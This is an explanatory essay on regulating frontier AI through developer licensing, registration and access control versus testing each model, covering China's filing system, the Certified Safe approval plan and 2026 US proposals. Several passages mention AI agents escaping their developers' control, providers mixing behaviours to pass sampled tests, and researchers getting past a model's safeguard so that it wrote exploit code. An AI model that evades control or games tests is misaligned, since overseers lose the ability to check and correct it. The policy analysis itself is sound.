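# Licensing AI developers and controlling access as alternatives to inspecting AI models and their outputs

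## What a regulator can check: models, outputs, developers and users

Licensing, registration and access control regulate AI through the companies that build models and the customers who use them. The usual alternative is to inspect the product itself. Interest in licensing rose in May 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, urged the US Congress to create an agency to license the development of advanced AI systems. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley later proposed a framework with both licensing and registration, according to *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a brief from Stanford University's AI institute, Stanford HAI. China already requires providers of public chatbots to file with the authorities before release.

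Licensing developers and controlling access matter most where inspection works badly. A regulator who cannot determine by testing whether a model is safe can still find out who built it and who wants to use it, though people disagree about how useful that information is.

### What a model is and where it runs

To train an AI model, engineers start with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, and run text and other data through it, usually to predict the next word or piece of a word. An automatic procedure changes the weights until the predictions improve. The finished weights are the model, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper on governing the most capable general-purpose models of its time ("frontier models"), stresses that this simple process produces surprisingly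 broad abilities. Dangerous abilities can arise without the developer foreseeing or even noticing them.

A model's outputs are what it produces on request, such as an essay, a picture, computer code or, if it can operate other software, a series of actions. Because a model's weights are hard to interpret, testers mostly send it requests and judge its outputs.

Developers add safeguards to make a model refuse, block or report dangerous requests. Some are part of the model's weights. For example, further training can make the model decline to explain how to build a bomb. Other safeguards are outside the model, such as a filter that scans requests and answers, or staff who close suspicious accounts.

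How much these safeguards achieve depends on where the model runs. Most people use frontier models through the developer's servers, where the developer can log or refuse each request, tighten filters quickly, or cut off a customer. But anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own or rented machines, without the developer's filters or logs. A user with some skill can also retrain the model to stop refusing requests, and no one can recall the copies once they have been downloaded.

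An early release by Meta fell between these two arrangements. In February 2023, the company let researchers apply for the weights of its LLaMA model. Within a week, according to Anderljung and colleagues, users had posted the weights on several websites in breach of the terms. Meta had screened the applicants, but this gave it no control over the posted copies.

### Four things to examine

An authority that worries about such a system has four places to look, and a different tool goes with each.

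| What the authority examines | What it looks at | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Results of tests, usually before release | Approval regulation |
| The outputs | Text, images, code or actions produced in use | Content and labeling rules, filters, monitoring |
| The developer | Security, procedures, staff, spending, past conduct | License, registration, entity-based regulation |
| The user | Identity, employer, stated purpose, history | Access control, know-your-customer checks |

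Approval regulation, familiar from medicines, bans the release of a product until an authority has accepted evidence from required tests. Output rules apply once the model is in use. China's labeling measures, in force since September 2025, require visible labels and hidden metadata on generated text, images, audio and video (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). These labels identify content as machine-made but don't show whether it is harmful.

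The lightest tool for regulating developers is registration, which requires a company to be on record with an authority but involves no judgment of the company or its product. Under licensing, a developer must hold the authority's permission before acting, and the authority sets conditions on that permission and can withdraw it. Entity-based regulation is a broader term for rules that apply to a company because of some feature it has, such as its annual research spending, and that govern its conduct as a whole.

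Access control limits who may use a model, or some of its abilities, and sets what proof of identity or purpose they must provide. One way to enforce these limits is a know-your-customer check, which requires the seller to establish who a customer is before serving them. A government can impose access control by law, or a developer can adopt it on its own, for instance through a trusted access program that reserves some abilities for vetted users.

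Statutes mix these objects. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) separates what triggers a rule from what the rule demands. The distinction helps explain California's SB 1047, a bill the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill's trigger was a property of the model, the amount of computation used to train it, but it would have required the company to write a safety plan and take reasonable care to avoid catastrophic harm. People commonly describe the bill as regulation of models, which is accurate for its trigger, but much of what an official would have read under it concerned the developer.

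### A registry that can refuse entry

The names of these tools don't reliably indicate what they do. The economist Milton Friedman gave definitions that are still useful in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), though his purpose was to argue against licensing physicians. Under registration, people who engage in an activity must join an official list, and the authority cannot turn away anyone willing to be listed. His example was a taxi driver whose number is displayed in the cab so that a passenger can report a robbery. Under certification, the authority vouches for a person's skill but leaves everyone free to practice. In most American states at the time, anyone could work as an accountant, but only people who had passed an examination could use the title "certified public accountant". Under licensing, anyone who practices without permission faces a fine or a jail sentence.

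Licensing, access control and inspection differ in the power to refuse and in the consequences of a refusal. *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (2024) describes licensing as placing the burden of proof on the applicant, whose activity is unlawful until they show otherwise.

Legal texts do not always distinguish registration from licensing. The US *Administrative Procedure Act*, in the National Archives' text, defines a license to include registration, permits, charters and any other form of permission. US rules on medical devices do make the distinction. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), registering a device establishment "does not in any way denote approval of the establishment or its products", and a company that suggests otherwise is misbranding its goods.

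China's registry is hard to classify. It began in March 2022 with recommendation algorithms, whose providers had to report basic facts within ten working days after starting the service, which is registration in Friedman's sense. The 2023 rules on generative AI repeated the requirement in nearly the same words, but officials then began to have models tested before release. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a study by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, drew on interviews with Chinese lawyers in the spring of 2024. It reports that companies with public-facing products had to open test accounts for provincial officials, who tried out the model themselves or perhaps had contractors do so. A company might retrain its model through several rounds until the Cyberspace Administration of China was satisfied.

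Scholars disagree over whether to call this registration or licensing. According to Bit Wise, Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that many firms merely register their security assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan wrote that officials treated registration more like licensing, because they withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with the model. One lawyer said that a company cannot really fail, because it adjusts the model and tries again, perhaps for a long time. The government publishes only successful filings, so outsiders cannot calculate a refusal rate.

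*Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) distinguishes two Chinese procedures that English writers often confuse, partly because of translation. Registration (*dengji*) mainly keeps records and requires no substantive prior approval. Filing (*beian*) requires a security self-assessment and ends with an official number, and a company that does not comply can have its release blocked. Applications that only call an already filed model can register instead. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports that 748 generative AI services had completed national filing and 435 applications had registered by the end of 2025. Digital Policy Alert (2026) recorded another 48 services filed in the first two months of 2026. The British register, which Pi, Li and Singh compare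 with the Chinese one, covers algorithms in central government. No regulator reviews its entries, and an agency can deploy its system whatever the entry contains.

By the definitions above, China's filing system is approval regulation despite its name, because the authority tests the product and can refuse it. The Chinese record is therefore weak evidence that registration can replace inspection. Everyone Bit Wise interviewed agreed that the first priority in these inspections is politically acceptable content.

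Some American schemes that are called registration are really licenses. People who keep certain dangerous pathogens and toxins must register under the Federal Select Agent Program. Anderljung and colleagues note that they must also pass a security risk assessment, follow handling rules and admit inspectors, which makes the program a license combined with access control. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, can end public trading in a company's shares by revoking its registration.

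Anderljung and colleagues observe that a government could license either an activity or an entity. A license to release one particular model, granted on test evidence about that model, is a form of approval regulation. A license to be in the business attaches to the company and carries over from one model to the next, and only this kind could relieve the regulator of testing. The regulator still needs a criterion for granting it. Stanford HAI says a licensing regime must have, among other things, clear eligibility criteria or standards for evaluation before release, and expects them to take months if not years to set up. If the criterion is that the company's models pass tests, the regulator must still inspect products.

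### When a test result carries no information

People often say that a regulator "cannot distinguish" safe AI from dangerous AI. The phrase has an exact meaning. A test cannot distinguish the two when its result is about as likely for a dangerous product as for a safe one. In the notation of probability, for any result R:

odds of danger after seeing R = odds of danger before × P(R | dangerous) / P(R | safe)

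P(R | dangerous) is the probability of that result if the product is dangerous, and P(R | safe) is the probability if it is safe. When the two are equal, the fraction is 1 and the result doesn't change the odds. For example, if 95% of safe models and 95% of dangerous models pass a test, neither a pass nor a failure should change how worried the regulator is. Real tests fall somewhere between this extreme and perfect separation of safe models from dangerous ones, and where they fall has to be measured.

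A test can miss an ability that the model has, sometimes because the provider arranged for it to. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) analyzes mathematically when a rule based on a limited sample of a provider's results can admit every compliant provider and exclude the rest. For some attractive requirements, such as a minimum accuracy for the worst-served group of users, no such rule can do both, because a provider can randomly mix several non-compliant ways of behaving and produce results that look compliant overall.

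Economists have studied a related problem in ordinary trade. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) describes a classification in which a buyer knows what petrol is without looking, judges clothes by inspecting them before purchase, and judges wine by drinking it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added goods whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after use, and called them credence goods. Car repair is the standard example. The driver can tell that the car runs again, but not whether it needed a new part or whether the mechanic fitted one. The losses can be large. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) cites a US government survey that classed more than half of auto repairs as unnecessary, and a Swiss study in which ordinary patients were a third more likely than physicians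 and their families to undergo one of seven major operations.

Markets for credence goods survive because other arrangements partly replace inspection. Dulleck and Kerschbamer discuss arrangements such as warranties, liability for inadequate treatment, and the separation of doctors from pharmacies, which keeps the person who prescribes a drug from profiting on its sale. These change what sellers gain from cheating without requiring customers to have the seller's expertise.

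*AI Certification* (2021) classifies an AI system's safety against rare threats as a credence attribute, which outsiders can detect only as a trend over repeated observation. It also describes "Potemkin" attributes, which outsiders cannot detect without information from inside the company. One response to both is to certify how an organization manages its work, as is done under the ISO 9001 quality standard.

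The comparison with car repair fails in two ways, however. A mechanic knows whether the part was needed, but a developer may know no more than the regulator about what its model can do, and no incentive can make a company reveal what it does not know. Also, a bad mechanic cheats his own customer, whereas a dangerous model may do exactly what its customer wants and injure a stranger. Friedman thought this difference mattered even for physicians. He saw no ground for intervention where an incompetent doctor harmed only his own patient, but conceded that this argument did not cover a doctor who set off an epidemic.

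Better testing would not prevent some harm to strangers, because the same output can serve both legitimate and criminal purposes. Suppose two people each paste a company's payroll software into the same model and ask for a list of the software's security flaws, the easiest to exploit first, with a sample input that triggers each one. The model returns the same text to both. One is an engineer at the company who needs the sample inputs to confirm that the flaws are real and later to check that the repairs hold, and the other is a thief who needs them to break in.

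An official who reads that text can tell that the analysis is correct, the flaws are serious, and the model is able to find them. The official can't tell from it whether a crime will follow, because the text is equally likely whether a thief or an engineer asked for it. Even a perfect test before release would have established the model's ability but not the user's purpose. The ability is dual-use, meaning that it serves both harmless and harmful purposes. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that automated discovery of flaws could even help defenders more than attackers, provided that defenders find and patch the flaws faster than attackers exploit them. If the developer blocks the answer for everyone, the engineer can't use it to fix the flaws, and if the developer allows it for everyone, the thief learns where they are.

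The two people differ in who employs them, whether they have any right to test that program, and what they have done before. A seller could ask for evidence of these facts about the user. But if thieves can obtain convincing credentials as easily as engineers can, a credential check is an uninformative test, because passing it doesn't change the odds that a user is a thief. Similarly, a license separates careful developers from careless ones only if the careless ones find it harder to get. Even an excellent check does little if the thief can download a comparable model without permission. Its effect therefore also depends on coverage, the share of the dangerous activity that takes place among the people the rule reaches.

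Views on licensing, registration and access control differ on when checking developers and users can replace checking models and their outputs. The answer depends on facts about the developers and users, and on how freely models circulate.

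## The case for testing each model before release

Some people who accept that present tests are poor think regulators should improve them and keep examining each model. They point to medicines and aircraft, which authorities approve one product at a time. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for doing the same with AI, begins with a drug that needed no approval from any authority. In 1937, the American company S.E. Massengill sold a liquid form of a common drug for strep throat after its laboratory had checked the flavor, appearance and fragrance. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. No one tested it for toxicity until doctors had reported deaths. In 1938, Congress required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it.

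Licensing Massengill could have helped only if the license had required a toxicity test. A register of drug companies or a list of the doctors who prescribed the elixir would not have shown that it was poisonous.

*Certified Safe* argues that frontier AI suits this kind of regulation. Training a frontier model costs so much that an agency would have few applications to examine. Developers all follow roughly the same steps, so the agency can place its checks between those steps. Developers also know far more about their models than the public does, and a company that needs approval has a reason to disclose what it knows.

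### From a training plan to a released model

The plan adapts the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) procedure for approving new aircraft designs. A hypothetical federal AI agency would run the procedure, which would cover models that take more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. No known model had passed that threshold when the plan appeared. The developer would need the agency's consent to move from each stage to the next.

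| Stage | What the developer submits | Who tests | What the agency decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | The amount of computation it expects to use | No one yet | Whether the project is large enough to need approval |
| Before training | The model's design, a timetable, predicted abilities, safety and security measures | The agency checks the predictions and the sites | Whether training may begin |
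| Training | Scores of intermediate versions, and a plan for the final tests | The developer, under inspection | Whether to pause training, and what the finished model must satisfy |
| Final testing | Test results, with arguments that they meet each requirement | The developer, while the agency repeats a sample | Whether the developer may release the model, and to whom |
| After release | Reports of incidents and of changes to the model | Both, at intervals | Whether to fine the developer or withdraw approval |

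Before training a model, the developer has to predict how well it will do on specified tests at several points during training. These predictions determine how much security the data center needs and which safety measures must be in place. Engineers routinely save intermediate versions of a model, so the developer can test these and compare the scores with its predictions. If a model already matches the best in the world a third of the way through training, the agency may halt the training. The developer therefore risks a pause if its predictions are too low and pays for security it doesn't need if they are too high.

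During the months of training, the two sides agree on the requirements the finished model must meet. Aviation requirements are very specific. For example, once it is 400 feet above the takeoff surface, a two-engine airliner must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2%. Unusual designs get extra requirements, and the Airbus A380 had 32. An AI equivalent might set a maximum rate of harmful answers on a published test of bias. *Certified Safe* does not list the requirements, and says a sufficient list would probably be longer than the plan itself.

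Under this plan, the developer runs most of the final tests, as drug companies and aircraft makers do. To catch cheating, the agency has full access to the trained model, repeats some tests without announcing which ones, and gradually builds a private collection of tests. If the model fails a requirement, the developer can offer more evidence, retrain the model and repeat many of the tests, or ask for approval of a narrower release. Approval covers only the uses the agency has written down, so a model approved for a company's own staff is not approved for the public. Approval can also include access control, with the test results determining who gets access.

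Testing continues after release because new software built around a model can make it more capable. Inspectors also visit the company to check that its safeguards are still running. The FAA has similar powers over aircraft, and in 2024 it grounded the Boeing 737-9 MAX until inspectors had examined the planes. No agency can take an open-weight model out of use in the same way, because it can't control the copies people have already downloaded.

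### What the power to refuse adds

A government could order tests without making release depend on them, but it would then lose the threat of refusal, which makes companies test more than they otherwise would. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) describe this effect in *An FDA for AI?*, using the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which can refuse a new drug, as their model. The threat works because a company usually wants its product on sale sooner than a cautious regulator does. Drug companies also earn most from their newest products and will need the same regulator's approval for the next one, which gives them a reason to behave well. *Certified Safe* expects AI developers to have the same reason, since their models lose their lead within about a year.

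Companies seem to work less hard once they have approval. Five years after the FDA approved the new drugs of 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to run follow-up studies. Carpenter and Ezell cite this count as a warning about oversight. It also suggests that companies had done their earlier studies largely because the FDA could refuse approval, though some long follow-up studies may have just needed more time.

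Supporters of approval can also argue that requiring convincing evidence before release would create a financial incentive to develop better tests. The history of drug regulation partly supports this, since trial methods and the FDA's standards developed together. But the same history supports introducing approval more slowly. A 1906 federal law let officials inspect drugs already on the market and remove them. Officials gained the power to refuse new drugs a generation later, after advances in pharmacology and the elixir deaths.

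### Where an AI model differs from a drug

Carpenter and Ezell doubted in 2024 that the conditions for drug-style approval of frontier AI existed yet. One difficulty is defining the product. Every pill of a given drug contains the same molecule, so results from thousands of patients are evidence about the same product. But people can change how dangerous a model is by training it further or attaching new software. Requiring fresh approval for every alteration would hold up routine repairs, while requiring it for none would let a developer win approval for one model and sell what is in effect another. Companies that build services on a model may also change its risks, but they often lack the expertise and access to test it properly.

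A drug that fails its trials also poses little danger in storage, whereas a thief can copy an unreleased model and use it. *Certified Safe* therefore calls for approval before training as well as before release.

A deeper problem is that no one knows all the ways AI might cause harm. Drug testers, for example, know to look for liver damage and can estimate how often it will occur. The economist Frank Knight used "uncertainty" for cases in which people can list the possible events but not their probabilities. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that with AI, even the list is incomplete. They compare red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find harmful behavior, with the stress tests that regulators apply to banks. Regulators ran stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis but did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. *Certified Safe* concedes that AI regulators cannot match the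 precision of the FAA's rule for commercial space launches, which caps expected casualties at 0.0001. It suggests that a regulator might instead require developers to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable.

A bad drug mainly injures the people who take it, but an AI model released in one country could injure people everywhere. Refusing to approve a dangerous model in one country does limited good if a foreign developer releases a similar one, so Carpenter and Ezell think common international rules matter far more for AI than for medicines. This problem would weaken a national licensing system just as much, but the difficulty of defining the product does favor licensing the company.

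*Certified Safe* grades 12 obstacles to approval and calls five of them "deep", meaning that approval cannot succeed without much more work. The five include writing a complete list of requirements, showing that a model meets it, and preventing a developer from secretly using an unapproved model inside the company. Another is the computing threshold. The plan cites a projection that the cost of training a model with the abilities the threshold implied in 2024 would fall from over $150 million that year to $1 million by 2028. The agency would then have reason both to lower the threshold, to catch cheap but dangerous models, and to raise it, to keep its workload manageable. The plan recommends starting immediately to improve the tests and draft the requirements, so that both are ready if a government adopts approval.

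Carpenter and Ezell would start with lighter rules, such as reporting duties, incident records and shared testing standards, and learn from them before deciding whether to require approval. They acknowledge that going slowly has a weakness, because the worst harms may be hard to recover from. They also point out how much drug approval depends on other institutions. Doctors control who receives a drug, insurers decline to pay for unrecognized treatments, and courts award damages. So the best-known system for approving products already relies on licensed professionals and a form of access control.

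### Who could block a release

In June 2026, the US government showed that it could stop a model without an approval system. Days after Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the commerce secretary placed both under export controls. According to the South African news site TechCentral, researchers at Amazon had got past one of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said they had only asked the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The model identified weaknesses and in one case wrote code to exploit them. Anthropic showed that less capable rival models could do the same, but had to disable both of its models worldwide for two to three weeks.

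An honest engineer might have made the same request, so the two sides could agree on what the model had done and still disagree about how much it mattered. Anthropic complained that the negotiations had followed no rules or protocol. Several proposals from that year would set such rules, and they differ mainly on who would make the decision.

In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry body that would test frontier models for dangerous abilities in biology and hacking, and for deception and risky independent action. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organization that polices American securities firms under government oversight. AI developers would fund the body, but independent technical experts would hold most of its board seats. At first, developers would submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once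 the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. Start-ups and academic systems would be exempt.

The chief executives of Microsoft and OpenAI welcomed the plan, as did Elon Musk of xAI. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, was more skeptical. TechCentral reports him as saying that comparable international bodies in finance worked because those who ignored them faced real penalties. Hassabis also wanted the rules to apply to foreign and open-weight models, but didn't explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit theirs.

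Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in a June essay for a federal agency like the FAA, with legal power to block unsafe models. In October, Anthropic confirmed that it was showing members of Congress a draft bill that would instead leave the final decision to a judge. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model's release or use only if there were an imminent risk that the model would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* adds that the threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or an AI system beyond human control. Developers would have to test their most powerful models, publish the findings, and admit independent evaluators.

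Anthropic's draft lets a developer release its model unless the government persuades a judge to stop it, so it is not approval regulation as *Certified Safe* uses the term. The difference matters most when the tests are uninformative, because an approval system makes the developer wait until it has convincing evidence, while the draft lets the release go ahead unless the government has convincing evidence against it. The government would struggle to prove "imminent risk" if no one can assign probabilities to the harms, and Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility that no one can. A judge's review does offer developers some protection against an arbitrary order like the one they feared in June. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing bill in the House of Representatives.

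None of these proposals had become law by mid-October 2026. Congress had not passed any federal AI law and was out of session until after the November elections. The Trump administration had rejected calls for more oversight, and Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior AI adviser until the end of June, had told the Financial Times that "there will not be an FDA for AI". Hassabis wanted the body he proposed to be running before the end of the year, but as of July he had not settled how it would enforce its decisions.

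### What a license or a list of users requires

The main argument against replacing tests with a substitute is that the substitutes also depend on knowing what a model can do. A government that licensed developers instead of approving models would still have to decide which companies need a license and how much security to demand. A company whose model can help design a pathogen needs stronger protection against theft than one whose model only translates text. Under access control, someone has to decide which abilities to reserve for vetted users, and a developer can't reserve an ability it doesn't know its model has. With a computing threshold, regulators guess a model's abilities from the size of its training run instead of testing it, but the guess gets worse as training becomes more efficient. *Certified Safe* is more critical of registration and disclosure, which it considers too weak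 for the risks.

However, the argument only shows that licensing and access controls need some finding about the model, and a rough finding about its abilities may be enough. A tester can establish that a model is able to break into a computer network by seeing it do so, but establishing that it is safe would require ruling out every way anyone might get it to cause harm.

An invented example shows why success on a test can be stronger evidence than failure. Suppose 60% of models with a dangerous hacking ability break into a practice network during a test, as do 1% of models without it, perhaps because the test has a flaw. A regulator who starts out thinking that a model has a 20% chance of having the ability should raise this to about 94% if the model succeeds, which is good grounds for reserving the ability for vetted users. If the model fails, the chance drops only to about 9%, because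 40% of the dangerous models fail too, so the regulator still has poor grounds for calling the model safe.

A mistake also does less harm when the decision is about access. Wrongly refusing to approve a model keeps everyone from using it, but if a regulator wrongly restricts one ability, an engineer who needs it can still get it by proving who she is.

Drug regulators already rely on similarly partial evidence. In some fields, Carpenter and Ezell note, they approve most or all new drugs based on "surrogate endpoints", such as tumor growth, which they can measure sooner than deaths. Experts still disagree about whether this is wise. A surrogate is useful only to the extent that it predicts the outcome people care about, and doctors can check this against the records of many patients. No one has comparable records connecting scores on a hacking test with large-scale harm, so a regulator would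 have to use judgment to choose the score that triggers a restriction.

Knowing a model's abilities also helps more against some dangers than others. To guard against criminals misusing a model, a regulator can combine a rough finding about its abilities with checks on its users. But Hassabis's tests and Anthropic's draft bill also address systems that deceive people or escape human control. The Straits Times reports that security concerns grew after incidents in which AI agents, programs that act without constant supervision, escaped their developers' control. Vetting customers does little to stop an agent from doing things its user never asked for. To judge that risk, a regulator needs evidence of how the model behaves as well as what it can do.

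## The case for licensing the developer

Inspectors who visit an AI developer can find out who can copy a model's weights, whether staff record near misses, and whether managers have ever delayed a product because of a bad test result. Supporters of licensing think these facts predict how often a company will build something dangerous. If they are right, a government can reduce the danger by deciding who may train advanced models and on what conditions, without determining whether each model is safe.

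### Checking what goes in

The basic argument comes from economists who studied occupations in which buyers cannot tell good work from bad. Because buyers pay the same for both, the better sellers earn too little to cover their extra effort and some of them leave, so average quality falls. In 1979, Hayne Leland showed that this problem is general in such markets. He found that a minimum quality standard, which he used to represent licensing, helps in a number of cases, although it is not usually the best possible remedy. He expected a profession that set its own standard to set it too high. Michael Metzger confirmed the general problem in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, but he also showed that licensing can still do harm under a different assumption about what sellers could earn elsewhere, so poor quality alone does not justify licensing.

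A minimum standard of quality also requires someone to measure quality. Shapiro (1986), in *Investment, Moral Hazard, and Occupational Licensing*, avoids this problem by treating a license as a rule about inputs. The authority requires a surgeon to complete a certain amount of training before she operates on anyone, rather than grading her operations. In Shapiro's analysis, more training makes sellers less inclined to cut corners. Such licensing may produce a net gain if buyers can't observe how much a seller has invested in training. If they can, it makes some people worse off and no one better off. Even when there is a net gain, buyers who care a lot about quality benefit at the expense of those who would have preferred something cheaper.

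Customers can't see most of what an AI developer spends on security or testing, but an official with the right to enter its building can. Even if customers could see every safety measure, they might buy the cheapest model, since a dangerous one may injure strangers. This makes the case for regulating inputs such as security and testing stronger for AI than for a service whose buyer bears the harm.

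But Shapiro assumes that the required investment leads to better work, which still has to be shown for AI developers. The benefits of occupational licensing have often failed to justify its costs. Kleiner and Soltas (2022) studied occupations that only some US states license and estimated that licensing reduced the combined benefit to workers and consumers by an average of 12%.

### How much a license could achieve

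For licensing to work, careful developers must produce dangerous models less often than careless ones, and the government must be able to tell the two groups apart. Suppose 2% of careful developers' models are dangerous, compared with 10% of careless developers' models, and each group trains 50 models. On average, the careful group will produce one dangerous model and the careless group five, or 6% of the 100 models. If the government licenses only the careful developers, the rate falls to 2%.

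The regulator achieved this without identifying any dangerous models, because it only had to know which developers were careless. But it kept 45 harmless models off the market to stop five dangerous ones, and it still doesn't know which of the remaining 50 is dangerous. The result would be better if the careless developers adopted the careful ones' methods to get a license, since the share of dangerous models would fall to 2% with all 100 models available.

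Now suppose that 6% of each group's models are dangerous, perhaps because the practices that make one group look careful have no effect on its models. Excluding the careless group leaves the rate at 6%, so licensing only halves the number of models.

A real licensing office would also make mistakes. If it licensed 90% of the careful developers and 30% of the careless ones in the original example, the careful developers would train 45 models and the careless ones 15. On average, 2.4 of those 60 models, or 4%, would be dangerous. The benefit of a license therefore depends both on how much developers differ and on how well officials can detect the difference.

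### Why regulate a company's management?

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes three stages at which a regulator can intervene in a company's work. The regulator can limit the results, such as the amount of a pollutant that leaves a factory, or prescribe the equipment and procedures the company uses. It can also require the company to study its own hazards and plan how to control them, which Coglianese and Lazer call management-based regulation.

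Rules that limit results work well if the government can measure those results cheaply. Rules that prescribe equipment work well if companies operate in similar ways and their technology changes slowly, because one rule then suits all of them for years. If neither approach fits, Coglianese and Lazer see a strong case for regulating management, since companies understand their own operations much better than officials do.

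Frontier AI mostly fits this description. Regulators have trouble measuring how dangerous a model is. Developers also change their methods so quickly that a rule prescribing detailed procedures could soon be out of date, even though they follow similar steps, which might seem to favor such a rule.

Coglianese and Lazer's main example is food. American meat inspectors used to rely on looking at and smelling carcasses, a method known as "poke and sniff" that detects bacteria poorly. In 1996, the US Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry companies to look for hazards at every stage of processing, identify the points where they could control those hazards, and set a limit for each point. When a company exceeds a limit, it has to find the cause, correct it, and keep the affected food off the market.

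Inspectors can examine the company's plan and all its records, but the company can use the plan without their prior approval. Inspectors can still take samples, and a company that ships contaminated food breaks the rules even if its plan was excellent. The department therefore regulates management in addition to checking the product.

A plan achieves little if the company ignores it. Coglianese and Lazer analyze this with a model of the company's incentives. Let M be what the company gains by carrying out its plan, which is negative if the plan costs more than it saves. Let P be the penalty it expects for having a plan and not carrying it out. A company that cares only about profit will follow its plan when:

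M > −P

Sometimes M is positive, and the government only has to make companies plan. A Massachusetts law, for example, requires companies to look for ways to use less of certain toxic chemicals but doesn't require them to make the changes they identify, on the theory that many of those changes will save money.

Following an AI safety plan can mean postponing a valuable product. Suppose a developer's plan requires it to delay a release if the model shows a dangerous hacking ability, and the delay would cost $50 million. If the fine for ignoring the plan is $100 million but the chance of detection is only one in five, the expected penalty is $20 million, and the developer gains by releasing the model. If the penalty is instead the loss of a license worth $2 billion to the developer, even a 5% chance of losing it makes the expected penalty $100 million. The threat of losing a license can therefore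 make a company follow its own plan when an ordinary fine may not.

### From application to withdrawal

Anderljung and colleagues' white paper and Smith's *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (2024), published in the legal publication Lawfare, describe most of the parts of a licensing system for AI. Such a system begins with a trigger that determines who has to apply, such as how much computation a company plans to use or how much it spends on research. Anderljung and colleagues would require licenses only for the highest-risk activities, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and milder rules seem inadequate. In 2023, they thought licensing existing models could burden developers more than the risks justified.

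A company that meets the trigger would have to satisfy the license's conditions, many of which are meant to prevent the theft of a model's weights. Smith suggests that developers train frontier models only in secure facilities, limit access to the weights, and protect them with hardware features. Developers would also need a program against insider threats, which could include vetting new employees and watching for signs that someone intends to leak or sabotage a model.

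Other conditions concern how the company manages risk. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that it assess the risks before each new training run and keep a register of safety incidents. It might also have to report serious accidents to the regulator. Even an empty register can be informative, because a company that has trained frontier models for years without recording an incident has probably overlooked some.

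After licensing a company, the regulator has to check that it keeps to the conditions. Anderljung and colleagues say this may require powers to demand information, visit sites and order audits, along with legal protection for employees who report problems. An inspector might find some violations without understanding the model, for example by comparing the list of people who can open the weights with the list of current staff, or by checking whether a risk assessment is dated after training began.

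Judging whether a security system would stop a foreign intelligence service is much harder. Smith notes that most people with the relevant technical knowledge work in companies or universities, and says the licensing body would eventually need its own specialists in machine learning and computer security. He considers placing it in the Commerce Department, the Energy Department or a new agency. He thinks speed may be its most important quality, wherever it is placed.

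If a company breaks the conditions, the regulator could publish its failings or fine it before withdrawing the license. Anderljung and colleagues reserve the most severe penalties for extreme cases, such as a company that repeatedly releases models useful to cybercriminals, ignores explicit instructions to stop, and so causes billions of dollars in damage. Supervisors in the European Union can already withdraw a bank's authorization. The US Securities and Exchange Commission can bar individuals from serving as directors or officers of public companies, and an AI law could similarly penalize managers as well as the company.

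Withdrawing a license would stop the company from training more models and from offering existing ones through its servers, but it wouldn't remove copies of open-weight models that others had already downloaded.

### Permission to train and permission to release

A government could require a license before a company trains a model, before it releases one, or both. Anderljung and colleagues compare a license for release with the rules for medicines, because the company would have to show that it had met safety standards before making the model widely available. A release license that the regulator grants model by model is approval regulation.

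Besides theft before release, they give two other reasons why a license for release may come too late. Developers often let staff and paid testers use a model before its official release, so it is unclear when deployment begins. A company might even keep a model to itself permanently and sell only the inventions the model produces. Aviation has a precedent for earlier control, since an American company needs a special certificate to fly an experimental aircraft, even for research.

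Smith adds the hardware as another possible stage and illustrates the sequence with Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft would need a license for the data center in which OpenAI trains its models. OpenAI would need one to train a frontier model there, and another to offer the finished model to customers. Smith also describes simpler arrangements. The government could issue a single license before development starts and attach conditions to every later stage. Or it could require a license only for release but refuse it if the company had trained the model insecurely. That would give companies a reason to train securely, but the refusal would come after any theft had happened.

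Both proposals include testing alongside licensing. Smith wants licensed developers to test their models during training, before release and afterwards, and would make permission to release a model depend partly on showing that it behaves safely. He acknowledges that the science of testing AI is "very much in its infancy". Anderljung and colleagues want outside experts to examine frontier models, and would use the results to decide how a company may release them.

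Requiring a license for training could make safety depend less on tests of the model. If testers overlook a dangerous ability, a well-run company that monitors its customers' requests has another chance to discover it. If the company has also protected the weights, it can then restrict the model.

### Choosing companies by what they spend

A licensing law has to specify whom it covers. Several early proposals for regulating frontier AI based coverage on the amount of computation needed to train a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the law should instead define coverage by company, for example by how much a company spends on AI research.

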